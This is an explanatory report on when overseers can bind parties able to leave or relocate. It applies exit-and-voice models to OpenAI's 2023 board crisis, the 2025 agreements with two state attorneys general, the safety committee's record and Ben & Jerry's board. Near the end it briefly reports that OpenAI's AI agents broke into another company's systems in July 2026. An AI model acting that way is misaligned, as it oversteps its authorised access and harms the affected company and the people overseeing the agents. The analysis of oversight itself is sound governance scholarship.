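# When the overseen can leave: oversight bodies that can be bypassed, and what has kept them binding

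## When an overseer's orders bind and when they can be avoided

An overseer has the right to inspect, approve or forbid what another party does, or to remove whoever does it. Company boards oversee executives, supervisors oversee banks, and monitoring programs now oversee AI agents. This right can be much weaker in practice than on paper, because the overseen party may leave or move, or somebody else may do what the overseer forbade. This section examines when an order binds a party that can go elsewhere.

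### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In a large company, for example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions send them.

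In their model the gap comes from information. A principal (a board, say) and an agent (a chief executive) face several projects that look alike until somebody studies them. The principal learns their value with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal knows the values, she picks the project she prefers. If only the agent knows, she accepts the agent's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out far worse. The agent then has real authority but no formal authority, and the minutes would still show the principal deciding. With invented figures of E = 0.2 and e = 0.8, the principal chooses in 20 per cent of cases, the agent in effect chooses in 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8), and in the other 16 per cent neither knows enough and nothing happens.

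E falls when an overseer has too many subordinates, faces a short deadline, or is one of many owners who each leave the checking to the others. An overseer can lose control this way even if the people being overseen stay. Aghion and Tirole mention directors who take no interest until they receive the annual report, and by then can do little except approve it.

The right to quit hardly matters in their model, because the superior's decisions never leave the subordinate worse off than no project would. They remark that it starts to matter once the superior's favourite project would hurt the subordinate badly. Oversight worth arguing about is mostly of that kind, since it consists of orders that somebody would rather not obey. An older definition, which they quote from the economist Herbert Simon, fits such oversight better. In Simon's account, a boss has authority over a worker only if the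 worker permits the boss to choose, and the worker permits this only within a certain range, the worker's "area of acceptance". For an overseen party with other places to go, the important question is how wide that area is.

### Leaving and protesting

The usual terms for leaving come from another economist, Albert Hirschman, whose book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways of reacting to an organisation that disappoints. Customers or members can go elsewhere, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. The idea grew out of the case of Nigeria's railways, where poor service led to no clamour for reform because, as Lowenstein (2025) retells it, the angriest freight customers had switched to private truckers and stopped complaining to the railways.

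So an easy exit weakens voice, but voice also needs some possibility of exit, since people who cannot leave are easy to ignore. For a long time it was unclear how these two claims fitted together. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach 2006) reconciles them by modelling exit and voice as a bargaining problem. A better exit option strengthens members who have already organised but gives others less reason to organise. Suppose, again with invented figures, that leaders and members divide something worth 1, and that each side would be left with 0.2 if the members walked out. Unorganised members are offered 0.2, just enough to keep them. Organised members can bargain over the 0.6 that a walkout would destroy, and an even split brings their total to 0.5. If the members' outside option improves to 0.4, they get 0.4 unorganised and 0.6 organised. Both amounts are higher than before, but organising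 now adds only 0.2 instead of 0.3.

Hirschman wrote mostly about people who leave an organisation because it has let them down, but an overseen party may leave to escape a restraint that everybody else wants to keep. An easy exit therefore weakens sensible orders as much as foolish ones. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) traced how opinions changed about the movement of capital abroad. Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants send wealth abroad without a trace, because rulers who could no longer seize that wealth had to govern more wisely. Adam Smith thought that the owner of capital, "properly a citizen of the world", would move it out of any country that taxed it too intrusively. Two centuries later, Hirschman saw the same mobility as a threat to tax and social reform, especially in smaller and poorer countries. In the largest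 countries, owners felt that they had nowhere else to go and argued their case at home.

### Exit, relocation and replication

Hirschman's "exit" covers too much for present purposes, and it helps to split off two neighbouring cases.

- **Exit**, in the narrow sense, is leaving the overseer's organisation or system: the cooks in a restaurant dislike the new manager's rules and all go to work across the street.
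- **Relocation** is moving the activity, or only its legal home, to a place under a different overseer or none: a club that may not play music after eleven reopens just beyond the town line. Shipowners can do it on paper, by registering a vessel under the flag of a lenient state.
- **Replication** happens when somebody beyond the overseer's reach makes the same thing: the school canteen stops selling fizzy drinks and the shop by the gate starts.

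The cooks and the club owner make a choice, and we can ask what they would lose by making it. Replication needs a separate test because the canteen has only chosen to obey.

### The largest order that binds

Let C be what obeying an order would cost the overseen party, in money or in anything else it values. Let L be the cost of leaving, meaning whatever the party would lose by exit or relocation. And let r, the reach of the order, be the chance that the same order applies to the party after it has left, perhaps because the new overseer has an identical rule, or because the old overseer's powers extend that far. Staying and obeying costs C. Leaving costs L for certain and then C again with probability r, which comes to L + rC on average. The party obeys if

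C ≤ L + rC,

and, for any r below 1, this is the same as

C ≤ L/(1 − r).

The right-hand side is the costliest order that still binds. It puts a number on the edge of Simon's area of acceptance. With invented values for L and r, it looks like this:

| Reach (r) | Largest binding order if L = 10 | If L = 2 | If L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
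| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Increasing an overseer's reach raises the ceiling slowly at first and much faster as reach approaches 1. With L at 10, going from no reach to 0.5 lifts the ceiling only from 10 to 20, so an overseer that has closed half of the ways out has gained rather little. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the ceiling to 100, and reaching 0.95 would double it to 200.

In the last column, where leaving is free, no burdensome order binds unless r = 1, in which case the party gains nothing by leaving. Hirschman reached much the same conclusion without algebra, arguing that a state cannot exist where leaving is almost free and people do it routinely. Among his examples are the Nambikuara of central Brazil, whose families joined another band when a chief became too demanding, so no chief ever built up much power. He added that open land does not always produce this freedom.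 Where lords already ruled over labourers, abundant free land plausibly encouraged slavery. In the terms used here, masters could not remove the attraction of leaving, so they made it ruinous to leave.

Hirschman also compared two governments that were losing people fast. East Germany raised L by force when it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Ireland, where emigration had reached 15 people per thousand each year in the late 1950s, adopted an economic plan in 1958 meant to give people more to lose by leaving. Emigration fell in the 1960s, but Hirschman left open how much was due to the plan and how much to a weaker British economy that needed fewer workers. Both governments could do little about r because their orders had no force beyond their borders. An overseer that can reach an agreement with the place of arrival can also change r, usually with less brutality than a wall involves.

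The inequality compares obeying with leaving, which assumes that a party that stays will obey. If the overseer cannot see what the party is doing, the party has an easier option, which is to stay and ignore the order. The problem is then the lack of information that Aghion and Tirole describe.

### Leaving together, and threatening to leave

An engineer's loss from leaving, L, depends on who else goes. An engineer who resigns alone loses a salary for a while, colleagues and a half-finished project. If the whole team resigns and another firm is ready to hire them, they keep their colleagues and perhaps the project, and L might drop from 10 to 2. Suppose an order places a burden of 5 on each engineer and has no force outside the firm. No engineer would leave alone over it, because 5 is less than 10, but each would leave if all the others did, because 5 is more than 2. Both outcomes are stable,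 and which one occurs depends on what each engineer expects the others to do. A public list of signatures can shape those expectations, as in the 2023 letter in which most of the staff of the AI company OpenAI threatened to follow their dismissed chief executive to Microsoft. If the new employer pays people to join, L can even fall below zero, and then they leave however mild the order is.

Getting everyone to act together is the difficult part, and the formal literature mostly skips it. Gehlbach accounts for the burden of organising but assumes that people manage it whenever they would benefit overall. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, also treat the problem as absent or already solved. Real groups often fail at this step, which is probably one reason boards can go years without facing a mass resignation.

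A group with a believable way out may never need to use it. In Gehlbach's model nobody ever leaves, because leaders who know what the members could get elsewhere always concede just enough to keep them. Clark and colleagues show that concessions also depend on how much the other side values keeping the group. In their game a government takes something worth 1 from a citizen, who can leave, protest or put up with it. The government gives it back only if the citizen would rather leave than put up with the loss, and only if it values keeping the citizen at more than 1. A credible exit is therefore necessary for influence but not sufficient. Likewise, an order above the ceiling will drive the overseen party out, but the overseer has reason to withdraw it beforehand only if the departure would hurt more than backing down. A regulator that does not much mind whether a firm stays can hold its ground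 and let the firm leave, while a board whose company would be worth little without its staff is in a weaker position if they threaten to go.

Influence is hard to observe when the overseen can leave. In Clark and colleagues' model, when the government can choose at the outset whether to take anything, a government that depends on a citizen who can leave takes nothing, so there is no protest. Quiet relations between an overseer and a firm could mean that the overseer is in full control, or that it stopped issuing unwelcome orders long ago. Open clashes tend to happen when one side has misjudged the other, so the cases that reach the newspapers are an unrepresentative sample of oversight.

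The best figures on threats that nobody carried out come from American workplaces. If workers vote for a union, their employer must deal with it, and the employer may threaten to close or move the plant. Bronfenbrenner (2000), in *Raw Power*, surveyed the lead organisers in 407 union elections from 1998 and 1999. Fifty-one per cent of the employers threatened to close all or part of the site. Unions won 51 per cent of the elections without a threat, 38 per cent of those with one, and only 24 per cent where the employer specifically threatened to move to another country. By the time of the survey, fewer than 3 per cent of the employers had closed all or part of the site, and half of those closures came after elections that the union had lost.

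That count came too early. In *Uneasy Terrain*, Bronfenbrenner (2001) went back to 156 workplaces where the union had won. By then, 12 per cent of the employers had shut all or part of the site, and 67 per cent of those employers had threatened to do so during the campaign. So most threats were idle, but the workers had no way of knowing which ones were.

The difference in win rates is an imprecise measure of the threats' effect, because the reports come from the union side and employers who threatened closure were also more likely to sack union activists and hire outside consultants. In elections without any threat, unions won 58 per cent in industries that are hard to move, such as health care, and 37 per cent in mobile ones, such as manufacturing. These industries differ in other ways too, but the gap fits Bronfenbrenner's reading that workers in a mobile industry know the danger of closure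 without hearing about it from the employer.

### When somebody else does it anyway

With replication, another source still produces the outcome T months later, even if the overseen party obeys fully, L is enormous and r equals 1. The order gains the overseer only that delay, so it is justified only if the delay is worth what the order costs. Suppose that a product does harm worth 3 a month and that keeping it off the market costs 10 (invented figures, as before). The order is justified if the delay lasts six months, which prevents harm worth 18, but not if it lasts two months, which prevents only 6.

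The sum is crude because it assumes that nothing useful happens during those months. They are worth more if someone uses them, for instance to repair the software that the product would attack or to pass a law that does reach the second maker. If the second maker is more careless than the first, the months are worth less, and if it is careless enough, the order does net harm. T also varies widely. It may be a few weeks for a method that anyone can copy from a published description, and about five years for a factory that takes five years to build. Nobody knows T in advance, and a party that dislikes the order has an interest in claiming that T is short.

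Replication also affects the choice between obeying and leaving. Once a rival sells the forbidden product, the party that obeys loses customers to it, and C rises. With L at 10 and r at 0.5, the ceiling is 20, so an order that cost the party 15 last year was binding. If competition has since raised the cost to 25, the order no longer binds, although neither the rule nor the overseer has changed.

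### Loyalty, bluff, error and reluctance

People obey or leave for reasons other than material gain or loss. Gehlbach distinguishes two kinds of loyalty. The first is a reluctance to leave, which the inequality can include as a larger L. It does members little good, since leaders can offer less to people who hate to leave. The second is a commitment to the organisation that makes members readier to argue from inside it, and neither L nor r captures that. They also don't capture a sense that the overseer is in the right. Someone who feels this may accept an order far above the ceiling, and someone devoted to a dismissed leader may leave over a trivial order.

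L and r are also guesses. The overseer cannot see L directly, and a party that wants a concession will make leaving sound easy. The party can be wrong too. Clark and colleagues consider a citizen who protests because she believes the government needs her, and then finds that it does not. A mistake about reach is just as possible. Suppose L is 10 and an order costs 30. A firm that puts r at 0.5 thinks the ceiling is 20, and leaves. If r is really 0.9, the firm can expect to pay 37 (10 for the move and 27 for the order that will probably follow it), when obeying would have cost 30. The overseer also loses the firm, at least for a time. A long reach therefore does little to keep parties in place unless they know about it beforehand.

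Finally, some overseers do not want to use the power they have. Aghion and Tirole give a respectable reason: a superior who overrules everything discourages subordinates from finding things out. A patient superior may therefore build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters and let the rest pass, even when she knows enough to object. Less respectable reasons include friendship with the people under supervision and fear of blame. In all these cases no order goes out, so C, L and r have no effect. An outsider cannot easily tell this restraint from weakness without seeing how the overseen party responds to an order it badly wants to refuse.

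## OpenAI's nonprofit board: the 2023 dismissal and the 2025 agreement with two states

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019, needing far more money than donors would give, its leaders created a for-profit subsidiary for investors and left the nonprofit's board in charge of both. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him four days later after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the company itself might have moved to another state, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated terms meant to keep the nonprofit in control.

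### A board that no investor could remove

A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its directors or vote them out. The directors owe their duties to the charity's purpose, and usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, describes how OpenAI added investors to this structure. The investors accepted a cap on their profits of up to 100 times their investment, and one subsidiary's agreement put the nonprofit's purposes ahead of their returns. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

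Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, thought this strengthened the board, since directors could make an unpopular decision without fear of losing a vote. The article appeared on 20 November, a day before the board backed down. Confino also mentioned that investors had leverage other than votes, above all Microsoft's ability to withhold the computing power that OpenAI's technology ran on.

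### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and giving no details. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, chaired the board but did not know that the other directors were meeting. They removed him as a director too, and he resigned from the company.

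Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and pushed to bring both men back in other roles. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch. By Monday Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America, and Nadella was publicly inviting anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI to join them at Microsoft. More than 700 of roughly 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped remove Altman three days earlier.

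Late on 21 November, San Francisco time, the board agreed to take both men back, although the directors' legal powers had not changed during those days. Most of the directors behind the dismissal, including Sutskever, Helen Toner and Natasha McCauley, resigned after Altman's reinstatement, according to Piedmont Exedra. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

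### Why leaving was cheap

The order was to accept the board's choice of chief executive. It had no reach over staff who left for Microsoft, because the directors had no authority there. An order could therefore bind the staff only if its burden on them was no greater than L, what they would lose by leaving, and L was small.

Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff more than salaries. It owned the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, and Altman had once told an interviewer that losing access to them would paralyse OpenAI's work. Microsoft also held licences to OpenAI's existing technology, so staff who moved there could have carried on working with familiar models. Employers that hire a rival's researchers normally get only what those researchers know. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, told Confino that the board had in effect handed OpenAI's intellectual property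 to Microsoft "on a platter".

OpenAI could not have used contracts to stop its staff from joining a competitor either. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids nearly every such agreement. Trade-secret law still applied, but it offers less protection against a company that already has a licence.

Employees also had money at stake. They were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors, and *Amoral Drift* reports that after the dismissal, investors began pulling out and considered valuing the shares at zero. The sale went through in February 2024, after Altman's return, at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

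The shares worked differently from Microsoft's offer, because an employee who left for Microsoft also risked losing the gain from selling them. The threat to the share sale raised C, the cost of accepting the board's decision, and removed most of the financial reason to stay under it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer's position is worth 10 if Altman returns, 4 at Microsoft and 3 at OpenAI under a new chief executive. She would rather leave than accept the dismissal, so her threat to leave is credible. But she would much rather have Altman back, so a letter demanding his return suits her better than a letter of resignation.

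### Bad handling, a bluff or a flaw in the design

The new board's special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate the dismissal. WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024). According to the summary, the old board dismissed Altman quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting him respond. The board expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

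The committee that ordered the review had a strong interest in closing the matter, yet several findings favour the directors who left. WilmerHale found that their public statement was accurate and that dismissing Altman was within their discretion, though his conduct "did not mandate removal". Good Morning America reported this last finding to mean that the removal wasn't warranted, which goes further, because a board may be free to remove someone without being obliged to.

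More about the dismissal came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now owns a rival, took the company to trial, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. Toner testified that the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour, including Altman's resistance to board oversight, and not on any single event. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the directors a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been weighing his concerns for about a year. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief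 says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

The directors had both material and time, but they shared almost none of the material with the staff or Microsoft. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them and called the affair "amateur city", Courthouse News reported. The case that the directors handled the dismissal badly is strong but limited. A fuller explanation might well have split the staff. But a week's notice would also have given Altman and Microsoft a week to organise, and an explanation would have saved the share sale only if it had also persuaded the buyers.

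The staff may also have been bluffing. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, so at least one signatory had a reason other than wanting to work at Microsoft. Nadella, who would have had to employ the others, feared that people would leave en masse, and he offered Altman and Brockman jobs partly to stop them from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. No one can know how many of the 700 would have left. Like the workers in Bronfenbrenner's surveys, the board could not tell an idle threat from a real one. A bluff of this kind also becomes more real as more people join in, because the value of staying, the invented 3, would soon have dropped towards zero.

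*Amoral Drift* explains the outcome by the company's design. The title is a phrase the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used for the way listed companies shed their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers shareholders a good price for a company it plans to run more profitably and less scrupulously. Each shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the result, so each sells. Boards anticipate this and become less scrupulous before a bid arrives. The standard defence is to take power away from shareholders, which OpenAI had done thoroughly.

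The chapter argues that OpenAI guarded against the wrong people. Startups have little cash, so OpenAI paid its engineers and Microsoft partly in claims on future profits. That made them "superstakeholders", who wanted profits as investors do and also controlled something the company could not replace. A shareholder who disagrees with the board can sell, but engineers and a cloud supplier can halt the company's work. The nonprofit directors were remote from daily operations and had no shareholders to warn them, so they may not have noticed how much power had shifted.

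The chapter's explanation is openly speculative, and later testimony does not establish why the staff signed. Loyalty to Altman or fear for an unfinished project would have produced the same signatures. The argument also combines motive and ability, which are separate. Profit shares help to explain why people minded the dismissal so much (C), while scarce skills and a waiting employer explain why they could do something about it (L). Engineers at a laboratory that paid only salaries would have a weaker motive, but they could still leave over any order they disliked enough.

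Most of the chapter's remedies are about pay. One is to grant staff more shares after about three years if the company has met its safety goals, and fewer if it has caused accidents. Somebody would have to measure safety, and many dangers would surface long after the shares had been paid out. Another is to fund salaries with bonds that penalise the company for abandoning its mission, for instance by turning into shares and diluting the other shareholders, but few investors want to buy such bonds.

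The board's bad handling of the dismissal probably determined how fast the staff united, but it does not explain why a united staff could win. The better explanation is that they could easily leave. The directors could in principle have let everyone leave, since a charity does not need a large company to exist. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified at the trial that the mission did not necessarily need commercial-scale computing power. But the same people would have gone on building much the same systems at Microsoft, under directors answerable to shareholders, and the nonprofit would have had little left to oversee.

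The episode is less informative about safety than people assumed at the time. Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI* (2023), written before the outcome was known, suggested that the realities of the industry might have defeated an idealistic model, but allowed that personal rivalry or a jeopardised share sale might explain the episode. Confino cited a New York Times report that Sutskever thought Altman was bringing products to market too quickly. But WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted the dismissal. Nobody has yet seen how OpenAI's staff would respond to a costly order given purely for safety reasons.

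### How two states gained a say

*Amoral Drift* ends by advising citizens who think AI is dangerous not to leave the problem to private arrangements. Two state officials already had a legal basis for acting. OpenAI's parent is a Delaware nonprofit, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents its beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even those incorporated elsewhere.

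OpenAI at first proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. Jennings opened a review in October 2024. After both attorneys general pressed the company, OpenAI said in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta in April to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had seriously misunderstood its charitable focus. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, a hostile reading of that letter, argues that the revised plan kept the look of nonprofit control while replacing a duty to put the mission first with a duty to balance it against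 profit.

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if the state obstructed the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reported that $19 billion in funding was at risk. OpenAI replied that it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). This doesn't contradict the Journal's report, since executives can discuss a move without planning one, but no document or named witness has confirmed the discussions. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Pledge To Stay In California* (2025) reported that Altman assured Bonta in mid-October that the company would stay and expand.

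The move offered OpenAI only a limited way out of oversight, because Delaware's authority does not depend on where OpenAI has its offices, and California's would have continued for as long as the nonprofit did business or held assets there. A fight over the move could also have delayed the funding. Still, the agreement with California begins with the headquarters, so the state evidently wanted to keep them. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether OpenAI got softer terms from the reported talk of moving than Bonta would have accepted anyway.

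### Which clauses stop a move

OpenAI and California Attorney General Bonta's office signed the 28-clause *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new company through a special class of shares, Class N, and owns about 26 per cent of it. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that this stake was worth some $130 billion at the time and that critics thought the deal had many loopholes.

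| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to | Effect on a move out of California |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep both headquarters in California, subject to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission and both boards' duties under Delaware law | Discourages it, but directors can justify it |
| 8 | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security, not investors' returns | None: the duty continues |
| 9–11 | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an approval right over safety matters and can halt releases | None: the powers continue |
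| 19(d) | 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to moving either headquarters | Announces it |
| 24 | The Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes | None: the same court stays in charge |
| 27 | The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing | OpenAI cannot end its duties by moving |

Clause 1 is weaker than the pledge to remain in California that news reports described. If the directors concluded that the mission required a move, the state would have to argue that they had misjudged their duties, and Delaware courts rarely second-guess business decisions that directors take with care and without a conflict of interest. Clause 19(d) gives Bonta three weeks, which is enough time to ask a judge to intervene, but it does not give him a veto. The three weeks start only once OpenAI has handed over all the material facts. Under clause 20, he can hire experts at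 the nonprofit's expense.

The agreement therefore does little to make leaving harder, but it does increase reach. If the company moved to Texas, it would still owe California everything in clauses 8 to 11, and a judge in San Francisco would still hear any complaint. That puts r close to 1 for those duties, provided California is willing to sue and can find out what the company is doing. The agreement names no penalty for a breach, so a court would have to decide the remedy.

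OpenAI has easier ways out than moving. Under clause 2, the nonprofit keeps control for as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its own board may decide to give them up. Material changes to the committee's authority require only 21 days' advance notice to the attorney general. The same notice period applies to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a cut in the nonprofit's rights. In each of these cases, the overseer would be surrendering its own powers with California's knowledge. The four events that require notice do not include a change in the state of incorporation, the step Tesla took in 2024 when it left Delaware for Texas, although such a change might well involve one of them. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, pointed out in November 2025 that the nonprofit's right to dismiss the company's directors is not exclusive. Others may be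 able to remove a director whom the nonprofit wants to keep, though only the nonprofit can choose the replacement.

The wording of clause 8 has also drawn criticism. It allows directors to consider only the mission in safety matters, and the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. An earlier version of the mission included building AI safely. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety without an explicit mention of it. OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal. It also agreed in clause 4 to publish its Charter, which contains the principles it says it will follow in carrying out the mission.

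Delaware's terms are nearly the same. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings made her approval conditional on nonprofit control, mission-only decisions on safety, a safety committee that can halt releases even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow them, and advance notice of significant governance changes. Her terms have no headquarters clause, and Delaware has little need for one. The overlap also helps because OpenAI would have to satisfy two attorneys general, each with a separate electorate, before it could expect no intervention from either.

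The agreements with the two states bind a charity and a company, but they do not address the staff's freedom to leave, which decided the outcome in 2023. Nor do they address how OpenAI pays its staff or its dependence on suppliers of computing power.

### The committee's record

Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that the public does not know when or why the delays happened. The committee has had its powers since September 2024, so the delays may predate the agreement.

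An order to delay a release is also mild. The staff keep their shares, colleagues and chief executive, and the product comes out later. With C so small, even a board with a low ceiling can order a delay. Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee can issue orders of that size. Only a much harsher order, such as blocking the company's main product for a year, would show whether the staff and the investors would accept more.

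Almost all the directors sit on both the charity's board and the company's, so they owe one duty to the charity and another to a company with investors. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals would have, but that directors who serve on both boards will find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies are OpenAI customers, to both boards. The company's board decides which directors count as independent.

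Clause 14 gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who, like Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI. He sits on the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the deal, describes the appointment as the bare minimum, with only two nonprofit-only directors out of 11, and as timed to calm an uproar over safety.

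In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 15 per cent over three years and asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they could verify. A company looking only for a compliant director would have picked somebody else, but he has one vote on the committee and none on the company's board.

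The committee's main weakness may be a lack of information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E is low, so members who learn only what management shows them will mostly approve what management proposes. Under clause 13, the nonprofit can demand staff and resources from the company free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. No public information shows whether the nonprofit has used this right. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that ensures safety. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) focused on how the Foundation was using its new resources. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year.

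An internal advisory group makes recommendations on routine releases and the chief executive or a delegate decides, so the committee depends on people inside the company speaking up. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or to work with outside experts. The three are in a dispute over their dismissal, and they acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI also contests the claim, repeated in the *Report Card*, that it disbanded the team preparing for catastrophic risks. In November OpenAI began letting four outside groups assess its models and safeguards from within, under the programme described in its *Our first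 phase of embedded assessments*. If their findings reach the committee unfiltered, E should rise.

The campaign Not For Private Gain checked all 20 concessions in September 2026, before Christiano's appointment. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, where it had seen no sign of a breach but could confirm little. It rated the other seven partly met, doubtful or not yet due. The doubtful ones included the duty to put the mission first in safety decisions, a rating that came after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. The campaign could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation.

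Clause 17 requires OpenAI to publish an annual report, and a frank one would resolve most of these doubts. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had published none by early September and appears to have published none by early December. The clause sets no deadline beyond "at least annually", so OpenAI has some room to argue that it is not late. The attorney general's office can meet OpenAI's senior managers every quarter and may know much more than the public. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Bonta to reopen the deal in light of the trial evidence, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). He reserved all his rights under clause 28. In November California sued OpenAI over the July break-in.

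OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. On paper the nonprofit would keep control, because the company needs its consent to create new shares with votes on directors, except for acquisitions and similar deals. A bidder of the kind Hart and Zingales describe could buy up the ordinary shares and still not choose the board. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm this publicly, and to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would continue. A listing would still affect the staff, who could sell their shares on any trading day instead of waiting for a private sale that a boardroom crisis might wreck. That would remove one grievance from 2023, but also a reason to stay, since people who have already sold lose less by leaving.

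## Boards meant to outrank investors: Ben and Jerry's and Anthropic

OpenAI's nonprofit came to outrank investors because the company had begun as a charity. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's set up such an arrangement on purpose when the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, and the AI company Anthropic did so later. At both companies, people whom investors did not choose may put a stated purpose above profit. Ben & Jerry's directors used this power against Unilever in 2021 and lost, while Anthropic's trustees have not openly tried to use theirs.

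### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their company in Vermont in 1978 and kept control of it through a special class of shares after it went public. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50 per cent from its peak, and buyers took an interest. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, reconstruct the terms of the sale to Unilever from the merger documents. Unilever became the only shareholder but accepted a board it could not choose.

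Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats. Independent directors held the other nine and elected their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. Vermont law lets the owners of a closely held company limit its board's powers as they see fit, and this board kept only a few. It had primary responsibility for the company's "social mission" and brand, and it decided who received the company's charitable gifts. Unilever held all other powers, including choosing the chief executive, who ran operations and finance.

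The later trouble came from the board's power over the brand. A majority of the board could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways the board reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity". The merger agreement also forbade Unilever to keep the board from doing its job and entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order against breaches.

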